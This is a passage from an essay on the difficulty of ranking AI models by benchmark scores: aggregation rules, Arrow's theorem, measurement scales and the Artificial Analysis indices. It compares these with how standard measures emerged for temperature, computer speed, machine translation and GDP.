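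Whether the order survives depends on how models do on the faulty questions. Let $e$ be the share of questions that are faulty, $a$ a model's success rate on the sound ones and $c$ its success rate on the faulty ones. Its score is

$$s = (1-e)\,a + e\,c$$

If model A is better than model B on the sound questions, B still comes out ahead when

$$e\,(c_B - c_A) > (1-e)\,(a_A - a_B)$$

Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, as in SWE-Bench Pro, and model A scores 5 points higher than model B on the rest. B would still lead overall if it scored about 12 points higher than A on the faulty tasks, which it could do by having memorised more of the official solutions.

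This advantage was less of a concern for ImageNet, where researchers typically trained their models on the same images. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) accepts that benchmarks rank models reliably, but only when the models are trained on the same data and tested on related tasks. General-purpose models don't meet the first condition, because each company uses its own data and can prepare its models for different tests. Zhang and colleagues found that benchmark rankings agreed much more closely when every model had the same preparation, which suggests that unequal preparation distorts ordinary rankings.

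Some rankings have changed when researchers corrected or replaced a test. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of benchmarks for turning ordinary questions into database queries, in which correcting the questions and answers could change how the tested methods ranked. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), five of six coding models keep their relative order from the previous version. The sixth, SWE-2, falls from third to last, and its score drops from 50.0% to 23.9%. The new version has larger tasks and stricter grading, so SWE-2 may be worse at that kind of work, but a buyer who relied on the old ranking would still have been misled.

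Rankings are also unreliable when models' scores are close together. A benchmark flaw that shifts one model's score by 2 points can reverse a 1-point lead but not a 20-point one, and the leading models often differ by only a few points.

### Averages and shared bias

Composite indices reduce some of these errors by combining many tests. Suppose the score of model $m$ on test $t$ is its true level $a_m$, plus a bias $b_m$ that affects the model on every test, plus a random error $e_{mt}$. The average over $n$ tests is

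$$\bar{s}_m = a_m + b_m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_{mt}$$

Averaging $n$ tests shrinks independent random errors by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which Dhar and colleagues rely on, so a typical error of 6 points on one test falls to 1 point in the average of 36 tests. The bias $b_m$ stays the same however many tests the index includes.

Averaging test scores can make a biased comparison more convincing, because it reduces random error but not a bias that the tests share. Suppose two models are equally capable, but one developer has trained on questions that resemble the popular tests, which adds 3 points to its model's score on each. With normally distributed errors, that model would score higher than the other about 64% of the time on a single test and about 98% of the time on the average of 36 tests.

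Biases of this kind are plausible because benchmarks have a lot in common. Land and Bikel found the same wrong answers in benchmarks that share source data. Desai and colleagues found that tests with a similar format sometimes agree more closely than tests of the same concept, so a model that handles multiple-choice questions well could gain on dozens of tests. Making the tests in an index more varied therefore helps more than adding more tests. If only a third of the tests share a 3-point bias, an equally weighted average contains 1 point of it.

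Comparing a model's scores across benchmarks can expose a bias in its favor on one test, because that score will look too high next to the others. If the bias affects every test, the comparison won't reveal it, and someone has to write new questions in a different format, keep them private, and check whether the model still leads.

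## Whether many scores can be combined into one ranking

Even if every score in an index were valid and unbiased, someone would still have to choose a rule for combining them, and the rule alone can decide which model wins. Suppose one model scores 90, 50 and 40 on three tests, and another scores 58 on all three. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 60 against 58. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the cube root, reverses the order:

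$$\sqrt[3]{90 \times 50 \times 40} \approx 56.5 \qquad \sqrt[3]{58 \times 58 \times 58} = 58$$

Each rule suits a different user. If the tests represent three separate kinds of job, equally common and equally valuable, the first model completes 60% of the work and the second 58%. If every job instead has three steps, one of each kind, and a failure at any step ruins the job, the first model finishes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% of jobs and the second about 19.5%, assuming failures are independent. Doubling every model's score on one test also can't change a ranking by geometric mean, a technical advantage that made this rule popular for comparing computers.

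The choice of average can matter much more than this. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated a published index of progress towards human-level AI that averages scores in ten areas, such as mathematics, vision and memory. GPT-5 scores 58 on the arithmetic mean, 16 on the geometric mean and 0 on the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more heavily. GPT-4 scores 27, 0 and 0 on the same three means. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and Fourati argues that a system that completely lacks one essential ability isn't general, however good it is at everything else.

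A single zero should make the geometric mean zero. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 only because Fourati replaces zeros with 0.0001%, and replacing them with 0.1% would double it to about 31. Raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30 would add 3 points to its arithmetic mean but raise its geometric mean from 16 to about 55. Fourati's own measure averages over a range of means, from harmonic to arithmetic, and scores GPT-5 at 24 and GPT-4 at 7. This reduces the problem, but someone still has to choose the range.

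### A vote with no winner

A tester who doesn't trust averages could ignore the size of the scores and count how many tests each model wins against each rival, but this can fail to produce a ranking.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | A | B | C |
| Test 2 | B | C | A |
| Test 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three models, A, B and C, take three tests. A beats B on tests 1 and 3, B beats C on tests 1 and 2, and C beats A on tests 2 and 3. Whichever model the tester ranks first, another beats it on two of the three tests. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem for elections in 1785.

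Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same cycle among real models, in older results on formal logic, one of MMLU's 57 subjects. GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had the shortest output, which counted as best, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. When they searched through combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures, they found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

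### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't specific to counting wins. Take any rule that turns the rankings from two or more tests into one overall ranking of three or more models. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always gives a consistent order, so that if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
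- If A is above B on every test, A is above B overall.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two, and not on where any other model comes. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single test always decides the result.

The general proof is longer, but a special case takes only a few lines. Suppose there are three tests that count equally, and the rule treats all models alike. By independence, when one model beats another on two tests and loses on the third, the rule must always rank it higher, always rank it lower, or always call a tie. For the table above, the first option produces a cycle, and the second produces the same cycle in reverse.

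The remaining option is to treat a two-to-one split as a tie. Suppose three tests rank the models ABC, BAC and ACB. A beats B on two of the three tests, and B beats C on two, so both pairs tie. Consistency then requires A and C to tie as well. But A beats C on all three tests, so the rule has to rank A above C, and this option breaks a condition just as the others did.

The theorem rules out a perfect all-purpose method of combining benchmark rankings into one. It doesn't rule out a sensible ranking of a particular set of models, and it has no bearing on whether people could agree to use one. But a designer has to give something up, since counting wins may not give a consistent order and relying on one favourite test lets that test decide the whole ranking.

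Most designers who combine ranks give up independence, so adding a model can change the order of two others. HELM, for example, ranked models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that each one wins. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with three models and nine tests, in which models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each. A fourth model is then added. Model 2 beats it on all nine tests and model 1 beats it on six, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16, although neither model's test results have changed.

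Gordienko and colleagues found a case in MMLU's world history questions where adding one model to a ranking reversed the order of two others. They ranked 15 models by their average place on accuracy, speed and output length, and Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, though a buyer choosing between those two would have no reason to care about Llama 2. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

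### Varied tests and stable rankings

Arrow's theorem doesn't establish how often a benchmark will run into trouble, or how serious the trouble will be. Zhang and Hardt tried to measure both on the leaderboards of the time, seven that average scores and eleven that combine ranks.

Their measure of diversity is 0 if every test in a benchmark gives the same ranking and 1 if the rankings look random. Their measure of sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move after changes that should be irrelevant. For benchmarks that combine ranks, they took the top fifth of the models and searched the other four fifths for the models that, when added, most changed the order of the top fifth. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones, which on average shrinks the gaps between models on a test but does not change their order.

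Shrinking the gap between two models on one test can change which has the higher average. Suppose model A scores 80 and 50 on two tests and model B scores 60 and 65, so A has the higher average. Randomising half the answer key of the first test cuts A's lead there from 20 points to 10. B's 15-point lead on the second test is now larger, so B has the higher average.

More diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. Among benchmarks that average scores, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with one measure of sensitivity, the share of model pairs that changed order, and 0.77 with another, the largest move by any one model. Among benchmarks that combine ranks, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tests ranged from common sense to maths, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst changes could reverse the order of 54% of its model pairs. On GLUE, which had a diversity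 of 0.16, they could reverse 11%.

These are worst cases, found by searching for the most damaging noise and sometimes randomising about 99% of a test's answers. When Zhang and Hardt kept at least half of the answers intact, the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% to 13%. The result for averages is also less surprising than it sounds, because this kind of noise works like a change in each test's weight. The order depends on the weights mainly when the tests disagree, and a benchmark meant to cover everything a general-purpose model does will contain tests that disagree.

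Gordienko and colleagues are more hopeful. Arrow's first condition requires a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings, but real rankings have structure. For instance, large models tend to be accurate and slow. Counting wins never produces a cycle if the number of measures is odd and the models can be arranged along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. In one MMLU subject, three measures each ranked a different model first out of three, but the models could be arranged this way, and the middle one beat each of the others on two of the three measures.

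They checked 198,702 combinations of models, measures and subjects, mostly with three to five models at a time. Counting wins gave a consistent order in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. This is compatible with finding cycles in 51 of 57 subjects, because one cycle among any three of the many models searched is enough for a subject to count. The rate of consistent orders also depends on the measures. It was 100% for three measures of accuracy, which is unsurprising because they differ mainly in how strictly they match the answer's wording, and 80.84% for one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

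When no consistent order exists, one proposal is to look for a model that beats every other model. If there isn't one, the fallback is to report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and let users choose within that group by their own priorities. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, 40 of 80 datasets gave a full ranking, 21 gave only a clear winner, and 18 gave a shortlist, which may be enough for a buyer. The remaining dataset gave nothing useful.

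### Scores instead of ranks

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that see nothing but rankings, so the size of the scores offers a way out. Here are possible scores behind the earlier cycle:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 90 | 60 | 55 |
| Test 2 | 50 | 62 | 60 |
| Test 3 | 65 | 40 | 70 |
| Average | 68.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

The rankings on each test are still ABC, BCA and CAB, but the averages rank the models A, C, B. Adding a fourth model wouldn't change these averages, and no single test always decides the result. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging because averaging counts the size of each win or loss, such as A winning test 1 by 30 points and losing test 2 by 12.

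This solution works only if a point represents the same amount of ability on every test. If test 2 is so hard that a point there represents four times as much ability as a point elsewhere, C comes first and A second. Zhang and Hardt also note that a test with widely spread scores can dominate the average, and that a plain average rewards progress on easy tests more than equally impressive progress on hard ones.

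The ECI's common scale is meant to solve this, but the order of two models can still depend on other models' results, because Epoch estimates all the models and benchmarks together. A new model's results can change a benchmark's estimated slope, which can change the order of two older models whose scores were close.

### Lewis's objection to the scale

To show how far apart models are, a common scale also needs equal intervals. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has them. A score on a maths test measures how well someone answers questions of that kind, which is only related to how good they are at maths. The person with the higher score is probably better at maths, but someone who gets 6 out of 10 isn't 50% better than someone who gets 4. Gaps in scores match gaps in maths ability only if the score reflects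 skill at those questions nearly exactly, and that skill reflects maths ability nearly exactly.

Benchmark scores fail this test most clearly. Lewis compares an autopilot with a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs. An autopilot that gives the correct inputs 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. For breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to succeeding 1% of the time could transform a field, and later gains might matter much less. An average that counts each percentage point equally would misstate the value of improvements in both systems.

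Elo does better because equal gaps in Elo mean equal odds of winning, and in chess, being good is very nearly the same as winning. Elo is less suited to measuring work. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. A manager who can detect differences of 1% will pick Alice almost every time, while one who notices only differences of 50% or more will choose between them almost at random. Alice's Elo lead would be huge with the first manager and tiny with the second. An Elo gap between two models therefore depends partly on how small a difference the judges can detect.

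The ECI's logistic curve sets the spacing between its scores. Under that curve, a rise from 50% to 88% on a benchmark represents about the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 98%. Under a straight line, the first gain would be almost four times the second. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with flat ends, and it fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve did ($R^2$ of 0.864 and 0.868). The data therefore can't show which spacing is right.

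Lewis concedes that this makes little difference overall. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of the ranks would look much the same. The larger worry is that the tests change along with the models. Epoch AI calls the absolute slope of an ECI trend meaningless but treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. Many of them test reasoning, which the new models of that period were trained for. Some of the acceleration in 2024 could come from this change in the tests. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because the fit may have correctly accounted for the steeper slopes.

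Epoch could fix the scale in two ways, but Lewis thinks both have serious drawbacks. It could use only benchmarks with the same slope, so that each unit of capability would change the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every test. That would produce a proper interval scale, but one that measures the ability to answer benchmark questions. It could instead let each benchmark have its own rising curve of any shape, a method called Mokken scaling, which assumes much less but recovers only the order of the models.

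Evidence from another field suggests that the spacing between models' scores is more fragile than their order. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated the quality of AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a method related to the ECI's, and tracked the price of a given level of quality. That price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of the models (an agreement of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but it changed the estimated rate of price decline by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the original figure.

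Lewis's argument is therefore strong against claims about how fast AI is improving, but weaker against rankings. Stretching or squeezing the tests' scales can't reverse the order of two models if one beats the other on every test, but it can if each wins some of the tests, which is common among the leading models.

### The Artificial Analysis indices

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted arithmetic mean. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on October 27, with a quarter of the weight each for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Six different models led its nine tests:

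| Test | Kind of task | Weight | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,812 Elo |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automating business software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full | 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% |
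| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra | 72% |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge, without made-up answers | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard exam questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58 and GPT-6 Astra second with 57, but that order depends on the weights. Opus led Astra by 4 points on FrontierCode and trailed it by 11 on CritPt, so moving ten percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to CritPt would reduce Opus's score relative to Astra's by about 1.5 points, more than its lead. (Astra's CritPt score comes from a lower effort setting than its overall score, so the exact figure could differ.) The company also has to choose how many index points 100 Elo points are worth, because the average combines an Elo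 rating with percentages.

No set of weights is neutral. Artificial Analysis acknowledges in *Intelligence Benchmarking* that its index may not suit every use, but calls it a more useful overall comparison than any other existing metric. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, consider it a mistake to base a general benchmark on each industry's share of the economy, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from only a few fields.

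The index's tests also change quickly. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that had become saturated. Three days later, it replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA and upgraded Terminal-Bench, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Version 5 added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, revised three other tests, and removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR. None of the nine tests in the index was there in its current form at the start of September.

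The new tests made the index harder and also widened the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model, from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. (The open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights.) The new version may be better at revealing a gap that was always there, or it may give more weight to tasks that open-weight models are bad at. A point in one version isn't the same unit as a point in the other, so the change doesn't show that open-weight models fell four times as far behind in two months.

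The effort setting can matter more than the model. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04. Its low-effort score ranks just below that of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, run at maximum effort. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 for $1.27 per task, so a buyer who accepts 3 points less than Opus's maximum-effort score can save about 87% of the cost. The index ranks combinations of a model and a setting, and a list with one entry per model leaves out most of them.

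With version 5, the company also launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an item response theory estimate across the company's evaluations, and shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. Having two measures makes sense, because replacing tests every few weeks keeps a ranking of current models useful but would make a record of progress hard to interpret. But people will use the Progress Index to judge whether AI is speeding up, so Lewis's objection applies more strongly to it than to the ranking.

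## Fields in which one measure became standard

Temperature, computer performance, machine translation quality and national economic output have all had rival measures, and in each case one became standard. This can happen through discovery or convention. In convergence by discovery, independent methods keep giving the same answer, so groups with no contact should arrive at equivalent measures. In convergence by convention, people use a measure because others already use it. Only convergence by discovery is evidence that the measure reflects something real. Most of the cases below involve both.

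### Temperature

Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that thermometer makers each used their own standard. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes, quotes the complaint from the book of the same name. Makers solved part of the problem with fixed points, events that seem always to happen at the same temperature. They could mark melting ice as 0 and boiling water as 100 on any thermometer and divide the space between into equal degrees.

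Thermometers made this way agreed at 0 and 100 but not in between, because liquids expand unevenly. The NYU notes give these readings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nobody could look up the true temperature to see which liquid gave the right reading. Hasok Chang's *Inventing temperature* (2007), a history of how scientists got past this difficulty, calls it the problem of nomic measurement. To measure a quantity $X$ when we can observe only $Y$, we need a law $X = f(Y)$, but testing that law would require already knowing $X$. The ECI has the same problem with the curve that links test scores to capability.

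In the 1770s, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers containing different liquids by mixing equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees, which should give a reading of 50. Mercury came closest, but the test assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature. Pierre-Simon Laplace later argued for air thermometers, but his argument also depended on an assumption about heat, which scientists then thought was a fluid called caloric.

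In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault avoided such theories and tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied how they were made. An object has only one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers give different readings for it, at least one must be wrong. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of one another.

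Regnault's test can rule out a bad instrument but can't prove that a consistent one is right. In 1837, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which turns heat into an electric current, and got −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers all came within half a degree of this, according to the NYU notes. The modern value is −38.8°C, so two different kinds of instrument agreed and were both more than a degree too low. Pouillet had calibrated them with the help of an air thermometer, so they could share its errors.

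William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supplied the missing theory between 1848 and 1854. An ideal heat engine takes in heat $Q_1$ from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest, $Q_2$, to something cold. In theory, the ratio of the two depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance drives the engine. Kelvin therefore defined temperature by

$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}$$

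For boiling water and melting ice, the ratio is about 1.366. If the gap between them is set at 100 degrees, melting ice must be at 100/0.366, or about 273 degrees above absolute zero. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Kelvin and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from the theory and found that an air thermometer needed only small corrections. The theory therefore explained why Regnault's best instrument had been so consistent.

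Agreement on how to measure temperature came about 160 years after Halley's complaint, and it is the clearest case here of convergence by discovery. Convention settled only the zero and the unit. Americans still use Fahrenheit, which causes little trouble because it converts exactly to Celsius. Temperature also leaves a lot out. A warm bath contains far more heat than a cup of boiling water, and 30°C feels much worse in humid air. People have separate measures for heat and discomfort and don't expect temperature to cover them.

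An AI tester could copy Regnault by using the same method to build two composite indices from separate sets of benchmarks, then checking whether they place the models in the same positions. Disagreement would count against the method, but even if the indices agreed, they could share a bias, as Pouillet's instruments did. AI has no equivalent of Kelvin's theory to settle the matter. Research on human intelligence didn't have one either, and there Spearman's and Thomson's theories predict the same correlations.

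### Computer speed

In the 1970s and 1980s, manufacturers often advertised a computer's speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. But one computer's instruction may do more work than another's. Suppose computer A runs a program in 10 seconds using 100 million instructions, and computer B runs it in 8 seconds using 64 million. A's rating is 10 MIPS and B's is 8, although B finishes first. Small artificial test programs such as Dhrystone were an alternative, but compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, could be tuned to skip much of the tests' work.

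A group of workstation makers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) in 1988. They were competitors, and none had much reason to trust the others' figures. Their first suite, from 1989, contained ten programs, mostly taken from real use. If a computer takes $t_i$ seconds on program $i$ and a reference computer takes $r_i$, the score is the geometric mean of the speed ratios:

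$$S = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i}{t_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Philip Fleming and John Wallace had argued for this rule in 1986. Rescaling a test can't change a ranking by geometric mean, so the choice of reference computer doesn't matter, whereas it can change a ranking by arithmetic mean. Suppose computer A takes 1 second on one program and 1,000 on another, while B takes 10 and 100. B's times are 10 and 0.1 times A's, which average 5.05. A's times are 0.1 and 10 times B's, which also average 5.05. Each computer therefore seems about five times slower than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, so the computers tie.

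The geometric mean scores A and B as equal, which would mislead anyone who runs each program once, because A needs 1,001 seconds in total and B only 110. Critics soon objected that the geometric mean doesn't track how long a user waits. SPEC kept it anyway. Its members were competitors, so a rule that no manufacturer could tilt by choosing the reference was useful to them, even if it didn't suit every buyer.

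SPEC displaced MIPS as the serious measure within a few years, but it had to keep changing. Compiler writers found a way to run matrix300, one of the original ten programs, about nine times as fast. That alone raises a geometric mean of ten programs by about 25% ($9^{1/10} \approx 1.25$). SPEC dropped the program in 1992. It also replaced its single score with two, one for integer arithmetic and one for floating-point arithmetic (calculations with decimals). The 2006 suite had 12 integer programs and 17 floating-point ones, according to *Benchmarking*, a set of lecture slides from UMass Amherst. The organisation and its rules have outlasted any particular score. The processor suites still leave out graphics, networks and price.

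### Supercomputers and LINPACK

Supercomputers have a single headline number, their score on the LINPACK benchmark. LINPACK began as a software library for solving linear equations, and its 1979 manual included a table of how long one problem took on 23 computers. Jack Dongarra, one of the library's developers, kept adding machines to the table. When the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers started in Mannheim in 1993, its founders chose LINPACK largely because results already existed for nearly every machine they wanted to rank. The main alternative was the manufacturer's theoretical peak speed, which requires no test. Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* notes that the list has come out twice a year since 1993.

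LINPACK became the standard by convention, and almost at once. Nobody had shown that solving linear equations represents scientific computing in general. Fast processors do unusually well on LINPACK because solving $n$ equations takes about $\frac{2}{3}n^3$ arithmetic operations on only $n^2$ numbers, so the computer can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Many scientific programs do only a little arithmetic on each number and spend most of their time waiting for memory.

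A newer test called High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) imitates programs of that kind. Its designers meant it to complement LINPACK, according to HPCG (2025). Its results now appear beside the TOP500. The table gives the top six from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), with speeds in petaflops (millions of billions of operations per second).

| Machine | HPCG rank | HPCG speed | LINPACK rank | LINPACK speed |
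|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 1 | 22.0 | 1 | 2,198 |
| El Capitan (US) | 2 | 17.4 | 2 | 1,809 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 3 | 16.0 | 9 | 442 |
| Frontier (US) | 4 | 14.1 | 3 | 1,353 |
| HPC7 (Italy) | 5 | 5.9 | 6 | 572 |
| Aurora (US) | 6 | 5.6 | 4 | 1,012 |

Fugaku has less than a quarter of El Capitan's LINPACK speed but 92% of its HPCG speed. Aurora is more than twice as fast as Fugaku on LINPACK but about a third as fast on HPCG. A laboratory whose programs resemble HPCG would choose badly if it relied on the main list.

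The Green500 ranks supercomputers by LINPACK speed divided by electrical power, which gives a very different order from the main TOP500 list. In TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026), the most efficient machine is KAIROS in Toulouse, at 73.3 billion operations per second per watt. KAIROS is 446th on the main list, and LineShine is about 700 times as fast. LineShine scores 52.1 on the same efficiency measure, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and ranks fourth on another test that allows the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI. Tom's Hardware argues that Western laboratories now design for that kind of work and care less about their LINPACK rank.

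These additions haven't displaced LINPACK. A machine's position on "the TOP500" still means its LINPACK rank, and the other lists get much less attention. But a shared measure ranks only those who take part. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China was known to have several machines in the fastest class but no longer submitted them. Seven months later, the Chinese system LineShine entered the list in first place. TOP500 (2026) reports that it was still first in November and that no other large Chinese system had been added.

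### Machine translation

Before 2002, the most trusted way to compare translation programs was to have people read the output, which was slow and expensive. BLEU, which researchers at IBM published that year, compares a program's output with a human translation automatically. For each length $n$ from one to four words, it finds $p_n$, the share of the output's word sequences that also appear in the human version. The score is

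$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is a penalty for output that is too short. Suppose the human version is "the children went home after the storm" and the program writes "the kids went home after the storm". Six of the seven single words match, as do four of the six pairs, three of the five triples and two of the four longer sequences. The score is 0.64, or 64 on the usual scale. If the program had written "soldiers" instead of "kids", the score would also be 64. BLEU counts matching words and has no way to tell a synonym from a mistake.

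Researchers knew about this weakness early on but kept using BLEU. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and this share was stable throughout, so BLEU had become standard within eight years of its introduction. In 74.3% of the papers, BLEU was the only evidence of quality, with no other metric and no overall human evaluation. That share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that were supposed to be better, but 89% of these never appeared in a translation paper at the main conferences other than the one that introduced them.

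The choice of metric could change the winner. In a 2020 contest for translating Japanese into English, NiuTrans came first on BLEU by 1.1 points, a lead that most papers would have treated as clear evidence that it was better. But the Tohoku-AIP-NTT system was very slightly ahead on chrF, a metric that compares sequences of letters, and human judges also ranked it higher.

Marie and colleagues suspect that people kept using BLEU because it made their results comparable with earlier work and because they felt they knew what a one-point difference meant. Reviewers could also enforce the habit, as when one was suspicious of a paper that reported a different metric and no BLEU score.

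But the scores were only partly comparable. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their scores with ones copied from earlier papers, often without checking that everyone had prepared the text in the same way. When Marie and colleagues changed only how they split one system's output into words and treated its punctuation, its score rose from 25.5 to 27.8, a gain twice as large as NiuTrans's lead. SacreBLEU, a standard program available since 2018, fixes this problem for those who use it.

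Averaging is another source of confusion. BLEU normally pools the matches from all sentences, which gives long sentences more weight, but researchers can also score each sentence and take the mean. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024) compared the two methods on 492 sets of system output and found a correlation of only 0.48. It also examined 345 papers from 2020 to 2023, of which all but four used BLEU and only ten stated their averaging method. Only 36 used COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings.

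BLEU was thus a convention that even its critics had to follow to compare their work with anyone else's. It may now be losing that position. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) describes COMET as the dominant metric for ranking systems, and reports that critics now object to relying on COMET alone, as they once did with BLEU.

COMET's success has also led some developers to tune their translation systems to score well on metrics like it. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest that measures how well each metric agrees with people about which systems are better. On a scale where 1 is perfect, BLEU scored 0.770 and a 2022 version of COMET scored 0.709. When the comparison included only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET rose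 to 0.770 and BLEU hardly changed. BLEU was more reliable in the full comparison partly because fewer developers had tuned their systems to score well on it.

General-purpose language models graded translations better than either, with GPT-4.1 scoring 0.849 and Claude 4 scoring 0.833. They were much worse at judging individual passages, where older metrics led. The conference doesn't settle its rankings with any automatic score. For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary ranking from automatic metrics. After about twenty years with one standard, the field now has several automatic metrics and relies on human judgment for the results that matter most.

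### National output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces for final use in a given period. One way to calculate it is

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + (X - M)$$

where $C$ is household consumption, $I$ investment, $G$ government spending on goods and services, $X$ exports and $M$ imports. Transfers such as pensions don't count as part of $G$, because nobody produces anything in return.

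Before the 1930s, national income estimates were mostly the work of individual scholars, who differed on what to count. In 1934, Simon Kuznets gave the US Senate official estimates showing that income had roughly halved since 1929. Kuznets wanted a measure of welfare and would have left out armaments and most advertising. But during the Second World War, the British and American governments needed to know how much their economies could produce for the war, and they counted military spending as output. No experiment could have settled whether military spending belonged in national output, and the governments' version became standard because it measured what they needed to know.

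The United Nations published its first System of National Accounts in 1953 and revised it in 1968, 1993, 2008 and 2025. Communist countries used a rival, the Material Product System, which counted goods and the services needed to make and deliver them but left out most other services, such as teaching and health care. If a country produced 80 billion roubles' worth of goods and 20 billion of teaching and health care, its output would be 100 billion under the UN system and 80 billion under the material system. The rivalry ended when the Soviet bloc collapsed and its former members adopted the UN system. China dropped the material system in 1993. Nearly the whole world was using one method about sixty years after Kuznets's first report.

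GDP has a firmer basis than BLEU because statisticians can use prices to add up steel and haircuts. AI testers have no such common unit for coding and chemistry. But much of GDP still depends on rules that could have been different. If someone marries their paid housekeeper, who then does the same work unpaid, GDP falls. When Nigeria updated its accounts in 2014 to cover industries such as mobile phones and film, its estimated GDP for 2013 rose by 89%, although the country had produced no more than before the revision.

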